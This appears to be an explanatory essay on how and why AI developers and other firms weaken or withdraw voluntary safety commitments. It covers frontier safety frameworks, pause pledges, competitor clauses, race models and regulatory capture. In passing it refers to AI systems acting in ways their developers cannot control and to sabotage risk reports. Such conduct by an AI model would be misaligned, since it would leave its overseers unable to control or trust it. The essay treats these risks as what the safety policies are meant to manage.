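# How and Why Firms Withdraw Voluntary Safety Commitments

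## What voluntary safety commitments are and the forms withdrawal takes

A voluntary commitment is a firm's public promise to do or refrain from something when no law requires it to. Firms make such promises about pollution, product safety and working conditions. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made them about catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a model might help someone build a biological weapon or act in ways its developers cannot control. In most cases the firm can change its promise without outside approval. Withdrawal is any change that makes a commitment less binding, whether the firm repeals the promise, weakens it or stops keeping it.

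The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to write some of them into law. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its policy voluntary in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and leaves statutory duties to separate documents. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large AI developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that policy. A company under such a law still chooses much of what it promises, but it may be fined for breaking the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

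### Three kinds of promise

Some commitments are pledges that many firms sign together, usually at a government's invitation. Every signatory accepts the same text, so the wording tends to be broad, and no single firm can rewrite it afterwards. A firm that wants out has to either announce its withdrawal or quietly stop complying.

A standing policy is different because the firm writes, publishes and revises it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's policy as a set of protocols it is "unilaterally adopting". When Anthropic announced the policy, it required its board to approve any change, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. However, both bodies are part of the company's own governance, and no outsider can veto a change.

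The remaining kind is the single public promise, made in a launch announcement, an interview or an essay. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A more recent example is the company's pause on the general release of new advanced models, which Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Two days later, Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version of its framework as current. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set the company's voluntary actions beside proposed principles for AI legislation. Such promises often have no version number or revision log, which makes them the easiest to let lapse.

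### The main AI commitments, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023, White House commitments.** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight points. They include red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults), protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and publishing reports on what new models can do. Where the points mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful than any then on the market. Eight more companies joined that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records.
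- **19 September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.** This was the first safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them.
- **21 May 2024, Seoul commitments.** Sixteen organisations agreed to publish safety frameworks of their own before the next summit, in France. The text, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds the company has set. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
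- **29 September 2026, White House Accord on Super Intelligence.** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page text that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported. It recommends internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

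### How a safety framework works

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed Anthropic with their own frameworks. The names vary (OpenAI has a "preparedness framework", Google DeepMind a "frontier safety framework"), but they share a core rule that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have a certain protection in place.

Suppose a developer promises that once a model can break into a mid-sized company's network unaided in half of all test runs, it will release that model only with filters that block 99 per cent of requests for help with an attack. The 50 per cent success rate is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. To find out whether a model has reached it, the developer runs an evaluation, for example by having the model attack 40 simulated networks and counting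 the break-ins. If the model breaks into 22, its success rate is 55 per cent and the filters are required.

The required safeguard also needs a test. The developer hires people to send the filtered model 1,000 disguised attack requests, and no more than ten may get through. If 40 do, the consequence is that the developer holds the model back until better filters pass. A promise to stop training or releasing models in that situation is a pause pledge. Anthropic's original 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026.

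For such a rule to be useful, evaluators must try hard to find out what the model can do, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The threshold also needs a safety margin, which Stelling and colleagues recommend because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. In the invented case, the developer might start preparing its filters when the success rate reaches 30 per cent.

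Anthropic's first framework combined thresholds and safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In 2023 Anthropic placed its models at level 2 and promised much stricter security and testing at level 3. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before any model reached level 3.

Few real rules are as precise as the invented one. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined often describe intolerable risk with words such as "severe", and most let the company decide whether to pause. Vague rules make withdrawal harder to study because outsiders have nothing firm to compare a later version against.

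### Six forms of withdrawal

The developer in the invented example could loosen its rule in any of these ways:

| Form | What becomes of the rule |
|---|---|
| Repeal | The developer deletes it. |
| Weaker wording | If the filters fall short, the developer "may consider" delaying release. |
| New condition | The developer will delay release only if no rival is selling a similar model without such filters. |
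| Relocation | The rule leaves the framework and turns up in a list of suggestions for the industry. |
| Replacement by a goal | The developer "aims" to stop 99 of 100 attack requests by the end of next year. |
| Non-performance | The rule stays as it was, and the developer releases the model without testing the filters. |

All six forms of withdrawal have happened. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both repealed and weakened commitments in its framework, according to Stelling and colleagues' comparison of the February and August 2025 versions. In February xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but it had removed that commitment by August. Elsewhere it changed "would" to "may", and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it might do so.

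Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added a new condition in version 3.0 of its framework. This lets the company justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. It is a form of competitor clause, a provision that lets a firm lower its safeguards if rivals proceed without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 also made one threshold less exact. Version 2.0 referred to AI that accelerates research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The change is easy to miss, and it gives the company more room to decide that a model has not crossed the threshold.

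The clearest cases of relocation and replacement by a goal come from Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, explain that under the earlier policy Anthropic itself was to meet a demanding security standard at a later capability level, meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights. The rewrite moved this standard to a set of recommendations for the whole industry. Although the standard stayed in the same document, the effect was the same as moving it to a weaker one, because Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

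The earlier policy also required Anthropic to produce an "affirmative case" once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. This document had to explain how the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic no longer promises to produce it. The company now promises to pursue targets in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap once a model reaches a redefined, higher threshold for automated research. It calls these targets "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

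A public goal still has some force. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, ahead of its January 2027 target. But a firm that misses a goal owes the public only an explanation, whereas a pause pledge requires it to stop if a required safeguard is not in place.

Non-performance is the hardest form of withdrawal to detect from outside because the text of the commitment stays the same. Some cases are minor. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. Ignoring a rule altogether is also non-performance, so the form of a withdrawal is a poor guide to its seriousness. The form does determine what evidence is needed to detect it. Outsiders can find a repeal by comparing two versions of a document,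 but to detect non-performance they need to know what the company did.

### Correction and retreat

A firm withdraws a commitment when it makes a change that leaves the commitment less binding, even if it has a good reason for the change. The withdrawal is a correction if the new rule serves the old rule's purpose at least as well, or if the old rule no longer served any purpose, and a retreat if the firm gives up protection the old rule was meant to provide.

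A firm may loosen a commitment to correct a poorly calibrated rule. After running evaluations behind schedule in 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the extra days had produced better tests and that a tight deadline encouraged rushed ones. This is plausible, but models improve quickly and can go twice as long between tests under the new rule, so whether the change is a correction depends on how much the tests improved.

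A rule may also turn out to be unworkable. The same policy referred to a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company found that its methods could not predict with confidence what a model would be able to do that far ahead. Dropping the margin still removed a safeguard meant to prevent a model from overshooting a threshold between tests.

Some voluntary commitments end because regulations replace them. According to the White House, the signatories of the July 2023 commitments intended them to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. If a company drops its pledge to label AI-made images because a statute now requires the labels, the safeguard remains in place.

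Many revisions make a policy stricter. In March 2025 Anthropic added a capability threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for outside review of the company's risk reports. A new version number therefore doesn't show whether a policy has become stricter or weaker, and a single revision can tighten some clauses while loosening others.

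The companies warned from the start that their policies would change. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary". The Seoul text also allows signatories' approaches to evolve, provided they explain why in public updates. This is a useful minimum, but companies do not always meet it. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies were adapting their commitments or retreating from them. The researchers also caution that a firm may simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

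Published reasons for changing a commitment help because others can check them, but they do not settle whether the change is a withdrawal, since a firm that is withdrawing can also write a good explanation. A company's own label for the change does not settle this either. In May 2025, Anthropic described an edit to one footnote in its policy as minor. The edit removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its level 3 security had to withstand. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control.

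Any reversal therefore raises two questions that require different evidence. The first is whether the promise now binds the firm less than it did, which can be judged by comparing the old and new texts and examining what the firm has done. The second is why the firm changed the promise. The texts are weak evidence for this, and it is more useful to know what burdens the promise had begun to impose, what rivals and governments were doing at the time, and who inside the firm wanted the change.

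Scholars of business and politics offer three explanations for why firms withdraw voluntary commitments. The first is that self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry or firm sets and enforces on itself, breaks down when firms can benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves. The second is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers public rules or regulators towards its own interest, so that firms have less reason to keep promises they made to avoid stricter laws. The third is gradual institutional change, in which a firm alters its rules in small steps that together amount to a reversal, though no single step looks like one.

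## Theory: why industry self-regulation holds or breaks down

A firm has reason to keep a voluntary pledge for as long as the pledge earns it more than it costs. Some of the return is reputation, which matters because customers pay more for a product they trust and good staff are easier to keep. The rest is political. If the pledge makes a binding law less likely, it saves the firm part of what it expects that law to cost. The firm therefore keeps its pledge while

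reputation gain + (fall in the law's probability × cost of the law) > cost of the pledge.

Suppose a developer's pledge to test every model before release costs it $10 million a year and earns it $4 million in reputation. A testing law would cost it $40 million a year, and the pledge cuts the chance of such a law from 0.5 to 0.3. This saves the firm an expected 0.2 × $40 million = $8 million, so the pledge's total benefit is $12 million and the firm keeps it. If lawmakers lose interest and the pledge cuts the chance of a law only from 0.10 to 0.05, the expected saving drops to $2 million and the total benefit to $6 million. The firm then withdraws the pledge, even though testing costs the same as before and the models are no safer.

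With these numbers, the pledge is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a law by at least 0.15. The firm therefore has little reason to restrain itself when a law is either nearly certain or very unlikely, because a promise can't change the probability much in either case. The firm may also withdraw because its costs rise. If a rival releases a comparable model and each month of testing now loses the firm customers, the cost might rise from 10 to 13, which is more than the return of 12.

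A reputation for safety can also increase a firm's sales revenue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses that build products on an AI system bear costs when it proves unsafe, so the provider of a safer system can charge them more for access. Competition among those businesses generally leads the provider to spend more on safety. This gives the provider a reason to prevent harms that customers notice, but a weaker reason to prevent a catastrophe whose costs would fall mostly on other people.

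### Forestalling a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled the political motive formally. In their model, consumers can act as a group to obtain a law, but organising takes time and money. Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth 20 to consumers and organising for it would cost them 12, so they organise. If firms voluntarily cut pollution by enough to give consumers 10 of the 20, the law would add only another 10. That is less than the cost of organising, so consumers don't organise and the firms avoid the stricter law.

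On this account, firms promise only as much as it takes to keep consumers out of politics. If laws become harder to pass, so that organising costs 18, a promise worth a little over 2 is enough and the firms can drop most of what they offered. Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms cut releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew. They measured that threat indirectly, by membership of conservation groups. Places with many conservationists probably also have customers and employees who care about pollution, so reputation may explain part of the effect.

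*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models agreements between polluters and regulators in the same way, with polluters taking part because a law might otherwise be passed. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003), the probability of that law depends on a contest of political influence, so a firm can also lower it by lobbying.

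Some firms want regulation. Innes and Sam (2008) list possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts, including the hope of spurring tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. A firm that already meets the standard gains from a law that burdens its competitors, so the political part of the inequality changes sign. Such a firm may keep its pledge because the pledge makes regulation more likely.

### Two rivals

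The inequality so far leaves out rivals. When a firm has one, the value of restraint also depends on what the rival does. Suppose two developers each choose either to restrain themselves, holding a model back until its safeguards pass their tests, or to race, releasing it at once. The table gives one firm's payoff in two different games.

| The firm | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
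|---|---|---|---|
| races | restrains itself | T = 5 | 3 |
| restrains itself | restrains itself | R = 3 | 5 |
| races | races | P = 1 | 1 |
| restrains itself | races | S = 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that races while its rival holds back gets the temptation payoff (T = 5), and the rival gets the "sucker's payoff" (S = 0). If both hold back, each gets the reward (R = 3), and if both race, each gets the punishment (P = 1). Each firm earns more by racing whether its rival holds back (5 against 3) or races (1 against 0), so both race and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given each of them 3.

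Repetition can change this. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, use these same payoffs to explain a strategy called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. Whether it works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what a payoff in the next round is worth relative to the same payoff now. If both firms follow grim trigger, a firm that keeps its promise earns R in every round, and a firm that breaks it earns T once and P from then on:

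keep: R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

break: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). For T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If getting ahead becomes more valuable, so that T = 9, the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75.

The discount factor reflects both a firm's patience and how likely it thinks another round is. If a developer values next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the competition will still be open by then, its discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That is enough to sustain restraint when T is 5 but not when T is 9. The threat of later punishment therefore does little to deter a firm that expects somebody to win the race soon.

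Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. If the rival needs two rounds to notice a broken promise, the firm that cheats collects T twice, and δ² rather than δ has to reach the threshold. For T = 5, the discount factor must then be at least 0.71. This gives a firm a reason to quietly stop honoring a commitment rather than openly repeal it, since rivals can respond to a repeal on the day it appears.

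### When each firm would restrain itself if the other did

The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the two highest payoffs change places. A firm does best when both hold back, perhaps because an accident would ruin them both, and worst when it holds back alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. With the payoffs in the table, a firm should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by racing however likely its rival is to hold back.

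*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that the stag hunt is the easier problem, since anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves it. The paper adds that repetition can give a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs of a stag hunt. This happens with the numbers above if δ is 0.6 and each firm chooses once between grim trigger and always racing. Two firms that both play grim trigger earn 7.5 each over time, while a firm that always races against grim trigger earns 6.5, so a firm does better to play grim trigger if its rival does. Against a rival that always races, racing earns 2.5 and grim trigger earns 1.5. With T = 9, racing against grim trigger earns 10.5, which is more than the 7.5 from grim trigger, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

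Conditional pledges follow from the assurance game. A promise to keep a safeguard as long as rivals keep theirs removes the risk of being the only one to hold back, and if both firms can check on each other, that may be enough. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) describes a model of an AI race in which the option of a two-sided voluntary commitment was highly effective at promoting the behaviour that was best for the group. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a conditional promise alone has no effect, because a firm whose rival has held back still earns more by breaking its word.

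The competitor clauses in AI safety frameworks are conditional pledges, but firms in either game might write one. A firm that wants mutual restraint has reason to specify what evidence about its rivals would trigger the clause and to promise to restore its safeguards once rivals adopt them too, while one that wants a way out does better to leave both points vague.

How dangerous AI developers think their products are partly determines which game they are in. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed pace. If the more advanced firm exceeds it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold does.

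Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development. The outcome depends on how the disaster rate compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms race. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in the assurance game. Above 1, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

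In the middle range, a firm can prefer mutual restraint and still do better by not starting it alone. With the disaster rate equivalent to 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while that rival races throughout, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This small difference is enough to rule out slowing down against a rival that will not respond. Fudenberg and Koh's model also implies that a firm may abandon restraint simply because it has lowered its estimate of the danger to its own profits. Firms in the model ignore harm to everyone else.

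There is little experimental evidence on such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play in pairs. In each round, players chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves paid more but raised the player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, unsafe play was no rarer at 90 per cent than at 60, and participants' attitudes to risk did not predict it.

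In a later, exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had just done so. Those who were behind also chose it more often, though the statistical evidence was weaker and depended on how the researchers specified the model. The results fit the idea that people in a race respond more to their rivals than to the level of risk. But in this game a setback affected only the player who took the risk, and the players were not companies.

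### Free riding and weak programmes

When several firms make a pledge, the whole industry gets the political benefit, including firms that have promised nothing. A firm that benefits from others' restraint without bearing its cost is free riding. Suppose three developers face the costs used earlier: 10 for the pledge, 4 in reputation and 40 for the law. The chance of a law is 0.5 if none or only one of them pledges, 0.25 if two pledge, and 0.2 if all three pledge.

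Each firm is better off with three pledges than with none, since it gains 4 + 0.3 × 40 = 16 for a cost of 10. But if one firm drops out, the chance of a law rises only from 0.2 to 0.25. That firm loses 2 in expected regulatory costs and 4 in reputation but saves 10. The other two stay, and the free rider benefits from their restraint, because if either left, the chance of a law would return to 0.5 and the firm that left would lose 14 to save 10. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, reached the same result in a model of firms under the threat of an emissions tax, where a subgroup still has reason to take part despite free riding.

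Such a subgroup is fragile. If competition raises the cost of the pledge to 15, one of the remaining two firms will leave. The last firm would then bear that cost for a reputation gain of only 4.

Firms can also free ride on each other's efforts to protect the industry's reputation and prevent accidents. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) explains that outsiders often cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, so they judge the industry as a whole. After the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, shares in other chemical companies fell too. Every firm therefore gains from a better industry reputation but would like the others to do the work of improving it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that one developer's carelessness could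 devastate the industry, yet competition rewards each developer for cutting corners while its rivals bear most of the harm.

The usual remedy is to punish firms that defect, but a voluntary programme has few ways to do so. Lenox notes that competition law stops firms from organising boycotts of a defector, and that a member facing a penalty can resign instead.

A programme that cannot punish or inspect its members may also attract the wrong ones, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose membership costs 3 in fees and paperwork. The membership badge is worth 2 to a careful developer that customers already trust, and 6 to a careless one that needs it to look responsible. If nobody checks what members do, the careless firm joins and the careful one stays out. Once customers notice which firms are members, the badge loses its value. An outside audit would keep the careless firm out if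 passing it cost that firm 10, more than the badge is worth to it.

Lenox found that dirtier firms were generally more likely to join the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective programmes rely on outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks of compliance. A long list of signatories to an AI pledge is therefore weak evidence of restraint if signing requires little and nobody checks whether signatories comply.

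### Promises that their makers can revise

Even a sincere firm has trouble making a believable promise about what it will do later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe the same problem for governments. Suppose the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain, but if people do build there, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees. Builders know this, so they build, and the government has to pay for the protection. This happens because the government remains free to do whatever is best at the time, and everyone can predict what that will be. It can happen even if the government has the facts right and plans ahead at every step.

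A pledge to pause costs an AI developer little at first, because no model has triggered it yet. By the time one does, the developer has paid to train that model and loses revenue for each month of delay. If the developer can rewrite the pledge at that point, rivals and regulators will expect it to, and they will trust the pledge less from the start.

The discount can itself cause the withdrawal. In the first example, the pledge earned the firm 4 in reputation and 8 in avoided regulation, at a cost of 10. If outsiders think the firm is as likely to drop the pledge as to keep it, they may give it only half the credit, which reduces the benefit to 2 + 4 = 6. The firm then has no reason to keep a pledge it would have kept if outsiders had believed in it.

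Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, thought the remedy was to give up freedom of choice. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled the idea that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on "the power to bind oneself". Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguishes commitments that reduce a party's freedom of action from those that change its future payoffs. An AI company could reduce its freedom of action by giving an outside body a veto over changes to its safety framework, or change its payoffs by putting up money that it forfeits if it breaks its word. In the example, a forfeit of 5 would make keeping the pledge worth 11, more than its cost of 10, even if outsiders were sceptical, and they would have less reason to be sceptical once they knew about the forfeit.

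A firm that cannot revise its rules cannot correct bad ones. This is a serious objection to binding commitments in a field where developers wrote their first frameworks for models that did not yet exist. But it supports limits on when and how a firm may revise its rules, such as a notice period or an outside review, at least as well as it supports complete freedom to revise them.

### Is restraint by one firm pointless?

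Developers who loosen a pledge can argue that keeping it would do no good if their competitors carried on, because those less careful companies would build the same dangerous models anyway. Anthropic made an argument of this kind when it dropped its pause pledge. The argument holds only if a firm's restraint would not change how other firms behave and the firm's own work was adding no danger.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each wants to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. When all three race, each devotes 50 per cent to this research and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a common rule cuts all three to the level that is best for them jointly, which is close to zero, the probability falls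 to 6 per cent. If only one lab cuts back to that level, the other two each cut back from 50 to 35 per cent and the probability falls to 57 per cent.

One lab's restraint thus achieves 27 per cent of what the common rule would. Most of this effect comes from the lab's own slowdown rather than its rivals' response. Each racing lab contributes a third of the hazard in the model, so if one nearly stopped and the others continued at full speed, the probability would still fall to about 61 per cent. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50 per cent research share. When the prize is small relative to the rest of a lab's value, a modest slowdown by one lab leads the others to speed up instead of slowing down too.

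The same model shows why a joint pledge on speed would not last without enforcement. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least 0.083. The three labs acting as one would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. Ignoring the harm its speed does to the other two labs adds 0.005 to the racing lab's threshold, and the contest for the prize adds 0.075. In this calibration, fear of losing the market undermines restraint far more than free riding on safety does. When Gan started from a 25 per cent risk instead, the contest mattered less.

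A leader's restraint reduces risk more than a follower's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm's capability determines the risk, so the danger stops growing once the leader slows to the pace of safety research, at least until the follower catches up. If the disaster rate is above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. A company well behind the frontier can argue much more plausibly that its own pause would make no difference.

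Restraint can also influence lawmakers, employees and rivals. A company that works under a strict rule shows lawmakers that the rule is workable, which may hasten a law that binds its rivals too. Restraint may also help the company recruit. Lenox notes that public campaigns against a firm can make it harder to hire and keep good employees. Rivals sometimes copy a pledge. Other developers may have copied Anthropic's safety framework, although the Seoul commitments also called for such policies. The argument that restraint is futile is strongest for a follower whose rivals ignore it, in a country where no law is expected. For a leader that regulators and competitors watch closely, the argument shows at most that acting alone is not enough.

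### What the theory predicts

If competition explains why AI companies withdraw their commitments, the record should show several patterns.

- **Withdrawal when rivals close in.** A shrinking lead or a new competitor raises the cost of restraint. In one version of Gan's model, the hazard reduction a lab demands for a month's delay rises from 0.050 with two labs to 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. Companies should loosen their pledges soon after rivals catch up or pull ahead. A firm that did so while comfortably in front would count against the theory.
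- **Pause pledges going first.** A promise to publish a report or run a test costs money, but a promise to stop can cost a firm its place in the race. Firms should therefore abandon pause pledges sooner than testing or reporting duties.
- **Copying across firms.** Once one company drops a safeguard, the others gain less by keeping theirs, so similar changes should follow elsewhere. Companies may also be reacting to the same outside event, such as the defeat of a bill. Copying is the better explanation when the later texts borrow the earlier one's wording or cite the rival's change.
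- **Conditional wording.** Firms that fear being the only one to hold back should replace flat promises with promises that depend on what competitors do.

The keep-or-withdraw inequality also implies that firms will withdraw their commitments when the threat of law weakens. Withdrawals at such a time would not alone show that competition was the cause, because the same pattern would appear if the firms' own lobbying had weakened the threat.

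## Theory: regulatory capture and what it can explain

Firms that lobby to weaken the threat of a law in ways that harm the public may be engaged in regulatory capture. The theory grew out of studies of industries such as railways, trucking and oil, where established firms often wanted regulation because it kept competitors out.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

The best-known version of the theory is George Stigler's. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. Stigler listed four ways an industry might want the state to use its power to compel people: to pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Subsidies are often less attractive than they look, because new firms enter the industry to claim a share. Stigler thought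 this was why American oil refiners preferred import quotas, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, to a direct subsidy.

Voters tolerate such policies because each voter loses little. A quota may be worth millions to a refinery but cost each driver only a few dollars, so the refinery lobbies for it and drivers never hear of it.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were stricter where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks competed with trains most directly. This pattern suggests railway influence, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report another explanation. Sparsely populated states have longer railway journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature concerned only with safety might have set the same limits. They add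 that Stigler's account fits poorly with the deregulation of American airlines and trucking soon after he published it, and with the environmental rules that industry opposed.

In 1976 Sam Peltzman turned Stigler's argument into a formal model. In it, the regulator needs support from consumers as well as firms and chooses the policy that wins the most support overall, so industry doesn't get everything it wants.

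Suppose a regulator is choosing how strict to make AI testing rules, on a scale where the public would most like 12 and the industry 0. At strictness s, a little more strictness gains w(12 − s) in public support and loses ks in industry support, where w and k are the political weights of the two groups. The regulator stops where the gain equals the loss:

w(12 − s) = ks, so s = 12w / (w + k).

If both weights are 1, strictness is 6. If the industry lobbies harder and k doubles, strictness falls to 4. It also falls to 4 if the industry lobbies no harder than before but the public loses interest and w halves. Someone who sees only weaker rules cannot tell which of these happened.

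### Capture through information and belief

Regulators know less about an industry than its firms do, and legislators usually know less than regulators. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) builds its theory on these gaps. Suppose legislators would require a safeguard if it cost $10 million but not if it cost $40 million, and the regulator discovers that it costs $10 million. The firm would like the regulator to keep quiet, and might repay the favour with a well-paid job later. If the safeguard costs $40 million, the firm doesn't need this favour, because an honest report already helps it.

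In Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, interest groups have more power when they gain from legislators' ignorance. The paper therefore rejects the idea that regulation simply goes to whoever will pay most for it. One remedy in the model is to reduce how much interest groups stand to gain or lose from the regulator's decisions.

Firms can also give officials too much information. The legal scholar Wagner (2010) used the term information capture for cases where the companies with the most resources submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 American government consultations about AI. After allowing for length, it found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments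 and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against information capture through public comments, but companies can also give officials information in private meetings.

James Kwak developed the idea of cultural capture from the financial crisis. Moss and Carpenter explain in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that officials absorb the industry's worldview until they sincerely believe that helping the industry serves the public. This can happen without the industry doing them favours or sending them piles of documents. After years of conversations with developers, an AI official might come to believe that any binding rule would give China the lead. This is hard to identify as capture because the official might have reached the same view independently, and might be right.

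*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviewed this theoretical work, along with models of revolving doors, where people move between regulators and the firms they regulate, and of coercive pressure on officials. But Dal Bó wrote that "empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of regulatory capture is scarce".

### What would prove it

Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars have too often accepted a good story as proof of capture. One often-cited example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to get the industry's new regulator abolished, because he expected it to become more and more sympathetic to the railways. The letter is good evidence of Olney's expectations, but it doesn't show what the regulator did.

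Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard. An investigator has to show what the public interest was, that policy repeatedly moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and caused this shift.

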